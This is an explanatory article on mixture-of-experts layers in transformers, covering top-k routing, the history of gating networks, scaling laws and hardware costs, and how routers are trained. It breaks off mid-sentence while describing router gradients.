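# Mixture-of-experts layers in transformers: conditional computation, gating networks, and routing under distribution shift

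## What is a mixture-of-experts layer?

A mixture-of-experts layer is part of a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. A small learned function, called the router or gating network, picks which experts to run. This lets a model store far more weights than it uses at any moment, and the design has become common in large language models. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS among the models that use it.

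### The block it replaces

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token and changes from layer to layer (the list has 4,096 numbers in Mixtral 8x7B). In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into the hidden state. The feed-forward block then transforms each hidden state separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length.

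In symbols, with $x$ for the hidden state that enters the layer, and without a normalisation step that Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, also leave out of their account:

$$h = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x' = h + \text{FFN}(h)$$

Both steps add their results to the hidden state, so a block that adds zero leaves the hidden state unchanged.

A dense model runs the same feed-forward weights on every token, whether the token is a comma or an integral sign. A mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ feed-forward blocks $E_1, \dots, E_N$ in place of the one, each with its own weights, and a router in front of them. The layer then works in four steps, which Yoon and colleagues set out in this form. The router multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $W$ to get one score per expert, the router logits:

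$$s = Wh$$

Each row of $W$ belongs to one expert, and that expert's logit is high when the hidden state points in roughly the direction of its row. Some models add a constant to each score. Next comes the selection of the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest logits. A softmax over the selected scores turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

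$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \;\; \text{for } i \in S, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

The model adds $y$ to $h$, as it would the output of an ordinary feed-forward block. This method is called top-k routing. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes it as the most common mechanism and notes that some designs replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert independently.

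The router is much smaller than the experts it chooses between. Mixtral has 8 experts per layer, so its router matrix $W$ has 8 × 4,096 entries, or about 33,000, while each expert has well over 100 million parameters.

### One token by hand

In a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, a token with router logits 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 goes to experts 1 and 2, which have the highest scores. Experts 3 and 4 do no computation for it.

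| Expert | Logit $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Softmax over all four | Softmax over the chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | does not run |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | does not run |

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and expert 1 returned (1, 0) while expert 2 returned (0, 2). With the weights in the last column, the layer's output would be (0.73, 0.54).

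The table has two columns of weights because both conventions are in use. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) set every unselected logit to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. For the older translation system in *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) get the same weights by dividing each of the top two by their sum. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) use the weights from the full softmax without rescaling them, so the token in the example would get 0.64 and 0.23 and the output would shrink to (0.64, 0.47). Dai and colleagues define their layer the same way.

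The conventions differ by a single factor, the sum of the chosen experts' full-softmax weights, which is 0.87 here. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) calls this sum the "retained mass". Dividing the chosen experts' full-softmax weights by it gives the renormalised weights. The choice of convention hardly matters when the router strongly favours a few experts, because the retained mass is then near one, but it matters a good deal when the scores are flat. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per layer, so if all 64 logits were equal, the retained mass would be one eighth, and without renormalisation the layer's output would be an eighth of its renormalised size. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, give this as the motive for renormalising, because without it a token with a broadly spread distribution gets a small output simply because most of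 the weight fell on experts that never ran.

The faint output may not be a defect, since it could be a sensible response to an input that no expert clearly suits. Either way, the two conventions produce different outputs from the same flat scores, and published descriptions sometimes disagree about which one a model uses. Yoon and colleagues write the renormalised formula for all four models they study, including OLMoE, whereas OLMoE's developers give the full softmax. It is therefore worth checking the code when comparing how models behave on strange inputs.

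### Conditional computation, and what "expert" means

A mixture-of-experts layer is a form of conditional computation, in which large parts of a network are active or inactive depending on the example (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*). The work per token depends on $k$, the number of experts used for each token, and the number of stored weights depends on $N$, the total number of experts, so a designer can raise $N$ while keeping $k$ fixed. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish Mixtral's 47 billion total parameters from its 13 billion active ones.

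The router chooses experts separately for each token at each layer. Neighbouring words may go to different experts, and the same word may go to different experts in different contexts, because the router works on the hidden state, which already includes context from attention. Each layer has its own experts and router, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. In Mixtral there are 28 possible pairs of experts at each of 32 layers. Dividing a layer into more, smaller experts allows far more combinations. Dai and colleagues count 120 ways to choose 2 experts out of 16, and more than 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 out of 64.

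The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns subjects to the experts in a standard layer, and what each one does emerges from training. Jiang and colleagues looked for subject specialists in Mixtral by counting which experts handled different kinds of text. Physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers all produced very similar distributions across experts at the first, middle and last layers. The patterns they did find were closer to syntax. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent a line of code.

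In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that subject specialists are hard to find because each expert serves a scattered collection of narrow features, which are recurring patterns that a separate tool extracts from the hidden states. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them into groups by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject should have all 20 in one group. The average was 11.3 groups, against roughly 16.6 for a random sorting, so the experts had some thematic coherence but were far from specializing in one subject.

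Muennighoff and colleagues report that OLMoE's experts show preferences for particular domains and vocabulary. Here, however, "expert" means only one of the parallel feed-forward networks and does not imply that the network is good at anything in particular.

### Where the layer came from

The idea is much older than the transformer. When one network has to learn several different subtasks, a weight change that helps with one can hurt another, which slows learning. To avoid this, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed using a set of small separate networks and a gating network that divides the training cases among them, so that a mistake on one kind of case changes only the weights responsible for it.

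The trick was to make the experts compete. Write $d$ for the desired answer, $o_i$ for expert $i$'s answer and $p_i$ for the share the gating network gives it. Earlier systems had trained on the error of the blend, $\lVert d - \sum_i p_i o_i \rVert^2$. Under that rule each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, and many experts end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues considered instead

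$$E = \sum_i p_i \, \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

Here each expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. The gating network raises the share of any expert that does better than the weighted average and lowers the share of any that does worse, which drives it towards a single expert per case. (Their simulations used a logarithmic relative of this formula that worked better, since it adapts the best-fitting expert fastest early in training.)

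"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" (1991) tested the method on telling four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of 4 or 8 very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data to reach the target error, while ordinary networks with about as many weights needed 2,200 to 2,400. Every system classified 90% of the new speakers' vowels correctly, so the mixtures learned faster but were no more accurate. In every run, the gating network ended up giving all but two or three experts a share of effectively zero.

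In 1991 the mixture was the whole model. It ran every expert on every input and took a weighted average of their outputs, so it saved no computation. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the next step to work from 2013 that stacked mixtures as layers inside a deeper network. That version still ran every expert, including those with very small weights.

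Shazeer and colleagues introduced the sparse layer in 2017. They put a mixture of up to thousands of experts between two layers of an LSTM, the recurrent network then standard for text, and ran only a handful of experts at each position. Earlier proposals for conditional computation had shown little practical gain, and Shazeer and colleagues attributed this partly to hardware. Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, so it is more efficient to switch large blocks on and off than individual units. They also added random noise to the router's scores to help spread the load across experts, and arranged the gates in two levels when there were very many experts.

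According to Fedus and colleagues, little followed until 2020, when Lepikhin and colleagues moved the layer into the transformer. Their translation model replaced every other feed-forward block with a mixture-of-experts layer and sent each token to at most two experts. Four years later, Mixtral replaced every feed-forward block.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was rare or absent in training. Shift is a matter of degree, and it is relative to a particular training set. Most developers give little or no information about their training data, so researchers usually have to guess whether a kind of input was rare in it. They can check this for OLMoE because Muennighoff and colleagues published its training data. About 95% of that data is web pages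 and 2.5% is code, and the rest is scientific papers, mathematical text and encyclopedia articles.

Several different things go by the name, and they need not affect a router in the same way.

The most familiar kind of distribution shift is a new topic or language. For example, a model trained mainly on English web pages might receive a land deed in Amharic. Almost everything about the input is unusual, from the characters to the legal conventions, and the model's hidden states may well fall in regions that few training tokens reached.

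Corrupted input is close to the opposite case. For example, text-recognition software might read "total" on a scanned invoice as "t0ta1". A person could still understand the word, but it now splits into tokens that rarely follow one another. If routing depends partly on surface form, as the Mixtral analysis suggests, spelling errors could change which experts run even when the meaning stays the same.

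An olympiad question uses symbols that are all familiar to a model trained on school algebra, but it requires longer and subtler reasoning. Difficulty is easily confused with novelty, though a token can be hard to predict even in ordinary text (a stranger's surname, for example). A test on competition mathematics will usually measure a mixture of difficulty and novelty.

An input can also combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, a user might ask for a sea shanty, written as comments in a database query, that explains a rule about capital gains tax. Sea shanties, database queries and tax rules are all common in web text, but they rarely appear together. A model may handle each part well and still fail on the combination.

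Real inputs often combine these. A misspelt question in Yoruba about an unusual drug interaction is at least two of them and perhaps three.

### Why routing raises its own question

A dense model runs all its weights on every input, so when it fails on an unusual one, the fault must lie in those weights. A mixture-of-experts model can also fail because it didn't run the weights that would have handled the input. In the four-expert example, suppose expert 3 could handle the token. Its logit was 0.1, so the router didn't select it, and no later step within the layer can bring it back. Sending a token to experts that do worse on it than others that would use the same amount of compute is called misrouting. It needs a different fix from a lack of ability, because the fault is in the router's small weight matrix, not in the experts.

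The router's linear map returns scores for any hidden state, and top-k always selects $k$ experts. This gives some reason for concern, because the layer has no way to detect that none of the experts suits the input. Subtracting 7 from each logit in the example gives −5.0, −6.0, −6.9 and −8.0. These scores are all very low, but the weights are still 0.73 and 0.27 because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The same holds for the full-softmax convention. The layer's output therefore does not use the overall level of the scores, although the raw logits still contain it.

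Selection is also abrupt. If expert 3's logit rises from 0.1 while the others stay fixed, the output doesn't change until that logit passes 1.0. Expert 2's weight then drops from 0.27 to zero and expert 3 takes its place. A small change in the hidden state can therefore swap in a different set of weights and make the output jump, which doesn't happen in an ordinary feed-forward block. The altered output then goes on to the next layer's router. Shazeer and colleagues described these jumps in 2017 as "theoretically scary discontinuities", but had not seen them cause a problem in practice. Their experiments used standard language modelling and translation benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about inputs far from the training data.

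Yoon and colleagues point out that the language-modelling loss, the penalty for predicting the next token badly, measures only the experts that ran. It doesn't measure how well a different set of experts would have predicted the token. Training on a great many tokens has shaped the router's choices on familiar text, but its choices on unfamiliar text are extrapolations from that training.

Lasy and colleagues argue that one expert can serve several unrelated features with little interference because those features seldom occur together. If they are right, inputs that combine things that were always separate in training might be a particular hazard, because they could bring such features together in the same expert. This is an inference from their argument, and they did not test it.

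However, Jacobs and colleagues split up their network so that learning one thing would not damage what it had learned about another, and weights that stay intact for a rare kind of input are an advantage if the router selects the expert that holds them. Some designs, including that of Dai and colleagues, also keep a few shared experts that run on every token, which reduces the harm from a poor choice among the others. Many experts may also be nearly interchangeable on a given token, in which case the choice would matter little.

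A mixture-of-experts layer lets researchers directly test whether a different choice of experts would have worked better. They can freeze the model, force one token through a different set of $k$ experts using the same amount of computation, and see whether the prediction improves. A dense model doesn't allow this test because it has no alternative routes.

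## How much capacity does sparse routing add, and at what cost?

Published parameter counts show how far a mixture-of-experts model's size and its computing cost per token can diverge.

### Total and active parameters

Yoon and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B at 30.5 billion total parameters and 3.3 billion active ones. The model runs 8 of 128 experts in each layer, or one sixteenth, yet about one ninth of its weights are active. The difference comes from attention, the embedding table that turns tokens into their first hidden states, and other parts that work on every token. With $M$ for the weights in the experts and $A$ for everything else, in billions,

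$$M + A = 30.5, \qquad \tfrac{1}{16}M + A = 3.3$$

which gives $M \approx 29.0$ and $A \approx 1.5$. About 95% of the model therefore sits in its experts. The same sums work for other models, though only roughly, because developers round the published totals.

| Model | Total | Active | Experts run per layer | Weights in experts | Everything else | Weights in one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
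| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 13B | 2 of 8 | 45B | 1.7B | 177M |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 8 of 128 | 29B | 1.5B | 4.7M |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21B | 3.6B | 4 of 32 | 20B | 1.1B | 26M |
| OLMoE | 7B | 1.3B | 8 of 64 | 6.5B | 0.5B | 6.4M |

Expert size varies widely between models, as the last column shows. One Mixtral expert has about as many weights as 38 Qwen3 experts.

### Smaller experts, and experts that always run

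A feed-forward block's output is a sum of contributions from the entries of its hidden vector. Cutting that vector into quarters, each with its own weights, therefore gives four small blocks whose outputs add up to the original's. Dai and colleagues apply this to a layer that runs 2 of 16 full-size experts. Cutting each expert into four gives 64 small ones, which take the same storage as the original 16, and running 8 of them takes the same computation as running 2 large ones.

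The number of possible choices rises from 120 to the 4.4 billion mentioned earlier. Each old pair corresponds to one of the new sets of eight, so the finer layer keeps all the old options. The router's choice for one token goes from about 7 bits of information to about 32. The number of pieces per full-size expert is called the layer's granularity, and raising it directly lengthens the router matrix, which has one row for each small expert.

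Dai and colleagues also wanted to stop experts from duplicating one another. If every token needs some common knowledge, whichever expert it goes to, then every expert has to learn that knowledge separately. Their remedy is to have a few shared experts run on every token, without a router weight, and to let the router choose fewer of the others so that the cost stays the same:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} E_i(h) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

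They tested both ideas by training small models on the same 100 billion tokens and measuring the loss on the Pile, a public collection of text. Compute in the table is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) needed for 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Total | Active | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, small | 0.2B | 0.2B | 2.9T | 2.060 |
| Hash routing, 1 expert per token | 2.0B | 0.2B | 2.9T | 1.932 |
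| Learned routing, 1 expert per token | 2.0B | 0.2B | 2.9T | 1.881 |
| Learned routing, 2 of 16 | 2.0B | 0.3B | 4.3T | 1.867 |
| 1 shared expert and 7 of 63 small ones | 2.0B | 0.3B | 4.3T | 1.808 |
| Dense, with 16 times the feed-forward weights | about 2B | about 2B | 24.6T | 1.806 |

Hash routing assigns each token to an expert by a fixed rule. At the same compute, it achieved about 70% of a learned router's improvement over the small dense model. At this scale, much of the gain came from having more weights, and good routing added the rest. The fine-grained model with a shared expert came within 0.002 of the large dense model while doing about a sixth of the arithmetic. Dai and colleagues treat that dense model as the upper limit for any mixture with the same total number of weights, which would leave almost nothing to gain from better routing. This conclusion applies to a 2-billion-parameter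 model and an average over ordinary text.

When Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in a trained model and ran one more routed expert in its place, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. This is limited evidence for including a shared expert, because every token in training had passed through it, and removing any such part would do damage. Training models without one is a fairer test. In that comparison, a shared expert improved most benchmarks, and the loss was nearly the same with 1, 2 or 4 of them (1.808, 1.806 and 1.811).

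Later papers differ on how much shared experts help. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts did significantly better than models without them, whereas *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which draws on more than 300 trained models, classes shared experts as a secondary factor. Both could be right, since shared experts could have a reliable effect that is still small compared with the effects of other design choices.

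### The gain over a dense model of equal compute

Researchers estimate how such models will behave at large sizes with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many smaller training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Nearly all of them measure cost in the same way:

$$C \approx 6\, N_{\text{act}}\, D$$

where $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Idle weights do not appear in this formula, so on this measure they are free.

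The first large study of this kind was discouraging about the long run. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and three different routing methods. Routing helped at every size they tried. They fitted

$$\log L = a \log N + b \log \hat{E} + c \log N \log \hat{E} + d$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights that one token uses, and $\hat{E}$ the number of experts, adjusted so that its benefit levels off. The effect of adding experts is $b + c \log N$. Here $b$ is negative, so experts lower the loss, but $c$ is positive, so they lower it less as the model grows. At some size the two cancel and routing gives no benefit. For the best of the three methods that point came at 937 billion active parameters, and for the other two at 85 and 83 billion.

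However, Clark and colleagues gave every model 130 billion training tokens, whatever its size, and they warned that the cutoffs would rise with more data. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argue that the fixed training length explains the result. A very large model with only 130 billion tokens is badly undertrained, and dense models cope better with undertraining. They ran over 100 experiments that varied model size, training length (16 to 130 billion tokens) and granularity $G$, and obtained

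$$L = 0.47 + \frac{18.1 + 2.1/G^{0.58}}{N^{0.115}} + \frac{30.8}{D^{0.147}}$$

where $N$ is now the total number of parameters. The numerator of the middle term shows what finer experts are worth. It falls from 20.2 with full-size experts to 19.0 when each is cut into four, and to 18.5 when each is cut into sixteen. Most of the benefit arrives early.

When mixtures and dense models each get their own best size and training length, the formula predicts that mixtures do better at every budget. Krajewski and colleagues calculate that a mixture trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and that the ratio passes 40 for budgets above $10^{25}$. The second figure is a very long extrapolation, because their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters. Even if all of them had been active for 130 billion tokens, training would have taken about $3 \times 10^{21}$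 FLOPs, less than 1/3,000 of that budget. *Towards Greater Leverage* reports a smaller ratio of just over 7 for a 17.5-billion-parameter model. That figure is better supported because the researchers trained the model to check their prediction.

The advantage of sparse routing shrinks when memory is limited. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, defined sparsity as the share of experts that stay idle for each token. With no limit on total parameters, more sparsity always lowered the loss for a given training budget. When they held total parameters fixed, the loss fell and then rose as sparsity increased. The sparsity with the lowest loss was higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets.

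Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, turned the same trade-off into advice for particular machines, based on more than 280 training runs with one expert per token. For each combination of training budget and memory, their formula gives the best number of experts per layer, where 1 means a dense model:

| Training budget (FLOPs) | 24 GB (one consumer GPU) | 80 GB (one data-centre GPU) | 640 GB (eight of them) |
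|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| $10^{22}$ | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| $10^{23}$ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| $10^{24}$ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The dense model does better when memory is scarce and compute is plentiful. The developer then has enough compute to train a model that fills the memory and uses all of its weights on every token, so saving compute helps little and idle weights waste memory.

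Mixtures can outperform dense models even at equal total size. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same compute budget. The versions with 2 and 4 experts reached a lower loss than the dense one and used 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token at inference, respectively. Because they needed less compute per token, they could train on more data within the budget. The claim that mixtures are always more efficient holds only for a developer whose sole constraint is the FLOP count.

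### Costs that the FLOP count leaves out

The most obvious of these drawbacks is the memory that idle experts take up. The next token may need any of the experts, so all of them stay in memory. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 61 GB, although any one token uses less than 7 GB of it. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters, which at the same precision would need about 1,370 GB, more than twice what the eight-GPU machine in the table above can hold.

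A model of that size has to be spread over many GPUs, so at each mixture-of-experts layer, every token's hidden state has to be sent to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to be sent back. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that spreading experts over more GPUs sped up training within one machine of eight GPUs but slowed it down beyond that, where the data has to cross the slower network between machines.

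Uneven load adds to the delay because the devices must wait for the busiest one. If one GPU out of eight receives twice its share of tokens, the expert step takes roughly twice as long. Load-balancing methods limit this imbalance during training. Some systems also cap the number of tokens an expert may take and drop the rest, so the dropped tokens miss some of their computation.

Even a perfectly balanced layer wastes some of the hardware, because GPUs are fastest on large blocks of identical work. In one configuration that Sarkar and colleagues describe, a GPU processes 4 sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time, with 2 of 96 experts per token. A dense block would handle all 8,192 tokens in one multiplication. Here each expert gets

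$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 4 \times 2}{96} \approx 171 \text{ tokens}$$

Treating this as one big multiplication can overstate the speed by up to a factor of ten.

Sarkar and colleagues then asked which design gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of GPU time. They fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs, with models of up to 79 billion total parameters, and combined it with a model of how fast each design runs on real hardware. When they counted only FLOPs, the sparsest model they considered was always best, in line with the earlier studies. But on 512 GPUs, the sparsest designs needed 1.70 times as much time per useful FLOP as the least sparse, and the finest-grained needed 2.66 times as much as the coarsest.

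With those delays included, the best sparsity, which Sarkar and colleagues define as the share of all weights that stay idle, was between about 0.915 and 0.963 across a range of cluster sizes and training times. By that definition, Mixtral's sparsity is 0.72 and Qwen3-30B-A3B's is 0.89. The best granularity was usually 4. Their formula implied that finer experts would keep lowering the loss, but in training runs the gain levelled off or slightly reversed at 8, so the case for very fine experts is weak on both delay and measured loss.

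They also trained four of the designs to see whether the ranking held up. At equal FLOPs, a model with granularity 8 and 126 billion total parameters had the lowest loss for much of training. At equal hardware time, a model with granularity 4 and 250 billion total parameters did best, because it kept the GPUs about 1.2 times as busy with useful work. The differences were small by the end of training. The exact optimum is also specific to the one type of GPU and set of training software they used, and better software for moving tokens between experts would shift it towards finer and sparser designs.

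### Fewer tokens for each expert

Splitting the work among experts also splits the training data. In a perfectly balanced layer, each expert trains on a fraction $k/N$ of the tokens. Dai and colleagues' small model routes each token to 7 of 63 experts, so its routed experts each trained on average on 11 billion of the 100 billion tokens, while the shared expert trained on all of them. In Clark and colleagues' 512-expert models, the average was about 250 million tokens per expert out of 130 billion.

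Mixtures need longer training partly because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. For a budget of $10^{20}$ FLOPs, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. Even with the longer training, each expert processes only about 0.8 billion tokens, a twelfth of what the dense model's feed-forward blocks process.

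In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) describe capacity as partly "lost" when an uneven router gives some experts too few tokens to train properly. They measure the capacity in use by adding up each expert's share of the tokens, capping each share at $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of experts. If four experts receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the tokens, the result is 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the layer uses a little over half of its capacity, although its parameter count still includes all four experts in full.

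Falke and colleagues warn that different routing methods often reach similar losses in small models, and that this similarity may not reflect how the methods behave in large ones. The warning is relevant to every scaling law above.

### What "capacity" means in these studies

Abnar and colleagues divide capacity into the number of parameters and the amount of computation per input. Sparse routing mainly adds parameters, and there is some evidence that parameters and computation help with different things.

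Dai and colleagues compared a mixture with 16.4 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters against a dense model with 6.9 billion, both trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The mixture was better at recalling facts (64.8% against 59.7% on the trivia test TriviaQA) and slightly worse at answering questions about a passage (32.9% against 34.9% on DROP). Abnar and colleagues also found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, which they tentatively attributed to less computation per token. In their tests, letting the models reason in writing before answering helped mixtures more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

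The results do not quite fit the idea that extra experts store knowledge while active weights are used for reasoning, because Dai and colleagues' mixture also scored lower on MMLU (45.0% against 48.2%), a test of school and university subjects where knowledge ought to help.

In the scaling laws, capacity means only how well a model fits text like its training data. Clark et al. measured loss on validation text whose statistics matched the training set, while Ludziejewski et al. and Sarkar et al. used the training loss. None of these studies deliberately changed the kind of data between training and testing. The benchmark questions come closest to such a test, but nobody checked how much they differed from the training text.

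Average loss is also a poor way to detect problems with rare inputs. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from an unfamiliar kind of text, and poor routing doubles the loss on it. If the average loss is 2, it rises by about 0.0002. The formula that Sarkar and colleagues fitted predicts the loss of held-out runs with an error of about 0.008, roughly forty times that increase.

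## How does the gating network learn where to send each token?

Gradient descent changes each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, so it needs the loss to vary smoothly with the weight. Under top-k selection, the output stays the same as an unchosen expert's logit rises, then jumps when that logit exceeds a chosen expert's. The slope is zero before the jump and undefined at it, so it doesn't indicate whether choosing that expert would lower the loss.

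*ProbMoE* (2026) says that conventional training treats the selected set of experts as fixed for each token and differentiates only the weights that mix their outputs.

### The gradient on a router score

Write $L$ for the loss on one token and $\delta = \nabla_y L$ for its gradient with respect to the layer's output $y$. With the set $S$ fixed, raising one logit $s_j$ raises expert $j$'s weight and lowers the weights of the other chosen experts:

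$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = g_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Putting this into $y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(h)$ gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = g_j E_j(h) - g_j \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(h) = g_j\,\big(E_j(h) - y\big)$$

and the chain rule then gives the result that Yoon and colleagues and *Router Drift Control* (2026) both derive:

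$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\; \delta \cdot \big(E_j(h) - y\big) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

The bracketed term is expert $j$'s output minus the mixture's output. If moving the mixture's output towards expert $j$'s would lower the loss, the product is negative and gradient descent raises expert $j$'s score. The 1991 gating network was trained in much the same way, except that the comparison included every expert.

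In the earlier four-expert example, the output was (0.73, 0.54). Suppose the loss gradient at that output is $\delta = (0.2, -0.5)$, so the loss would fall if the first number decreased and the second increased.

| Expert | Output | Weight $g$ | Output minus mixture | Product with $\delta$ | Gradient on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.73 | (0.27, −0.54) | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0.27 | (−0.73, 1.46) | −0.88 | −0.24 |
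| 3 | not computed | none | none | none | 0 |
| 4 | not computed | none | none | none | 0 |

A step of size 1 on the scores would move them from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.76 and 1.24. The weights would become 0.63 and 0.37, and the output would move in the right direction, to (0.63, 0.74). Real training updates the router matrix instead of changing the scores directly. The gradient on row $j$ is the number in the last column times the hidden state $h$, so the update also shifts the scores of other tokens with similar hidden states.

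The two gradients cancel because the weights of the chosen experts always sum to one. One token can therefore only move weight from one chosen expert to another. With $k = 1$, the single weight is always 1, so the gradient is zero. Shazeer and colleagues noted that their gate weights have nonzero derivatives if $k > 1$.

Designs that run one expert per token therefore use a weight that can vary on its own. *StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the chosen expert's output by a sigmoid of that expert's score. Training raises this multiplier if the expert helps with the token and lowers it if the expert hurts.

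### What the router never finds out

Suppose expert 3 would have returned (−1, 3), a much better direction for this $\delta$ than the output of either chosen expert. The calculation above would be the same, because the layer never computed expert 3's output.

An unchosen expert's score gets zero gradient only if the weights are renormalised over the chosen experts. When a model keeps the full softmax weights, as OLMoE does, raising an unchosen score takes weight away from the chosen experts and shrinks the output, so the score does receive a gradient. That gradient is $-p_j\, \delta \cdot y$, where $p_j$ is the expert's full-softmax weight. For expert 3 it is about 0.01, which lowers the score slightly. But $E_j$ doesn't appear in this expression either, so the update depends on the size of the output and not on what expert 3 would have contributed.

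Yoon and colleagues call this the "counterfactual blind spot". Balancing losses don't remove it because they depend on how the router spreads tokens, not on how well another route would have predicted a given token. When the researchers tested unchosen routes in trained models, they found better ones mainly for tokens that were hard to predict.

An expert that the router didn't choose for a token can still be chosen for it later. Other tokens do select expert 3, and those tokens update both its weights and its row of the router, as *Router Drift Control* points out. Expert 2's score might also fall below 0.1 after several bad results, and expert 3 would then replace it. Expert 3 would be chosen because it had the next-highest score, regardless of the quality of its answer. The formula starts comparing expert 3 with the mixture only after expert 3 has run.

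### Making the router try other experts

The oldest remedy in sparse layers is noise. Shazeer and colleagues add a random amount to each score before the selection:

$$\tilde{s}_i = (Wh)_i + \epsilon_i \ln\!\left(1 + e^{(W_{\text{noise}} h)_i}\right), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The layer runs the $k$ experts with the highest $\tilde{s}$ and takes the softmax over those noisy scores. The logarithm is always positive and sets the standard deviation of the noise. Because $W_{\text{noise}}$ is a second learned matrix, the standard deviation can differ between experts and tokens. Both matrices start at zero, so at first each score is only noise with a standard deviation of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and every expert is equally likely to run.

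If the spread stayed at 0.69 in the example, expert 3 would overtake expert 2 in about 18% of draws, and expert 4 would in about 2%. Noise therefore mostly brings in experts that narrowly missed being selected. An expert with a very low score for a token always has some chance of running, but that chance can be negligible.

*VER* (2025), a paper on robot learning, encourages exploration by starting with every expert active and gradually lowering $k$, the number of active experts. The router is small and adapts much faster than the large network around it, so random fluctuations early in training can lock it into a subset of experts that depends on the random seed. With the gradual schedule, experts' activation frequencies converged more consistently across ten seeds.

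Other methods change the gradient. DenseMixer keeps top-k selection in the forward pass but ignores it in the backward pass, so that a gradient reaches every expert's routing weight (*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) sets out the derivation). The gradient on an expert's routing weight is the product of $\delta$ and the expert's output, so training has to run the experts that the sparse layer was meant to skip.

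A cheaper alternative is to draw the set $S$ at random from a distribution $\pi$ that the router defines. The gradient of the expected loss then has two parts:

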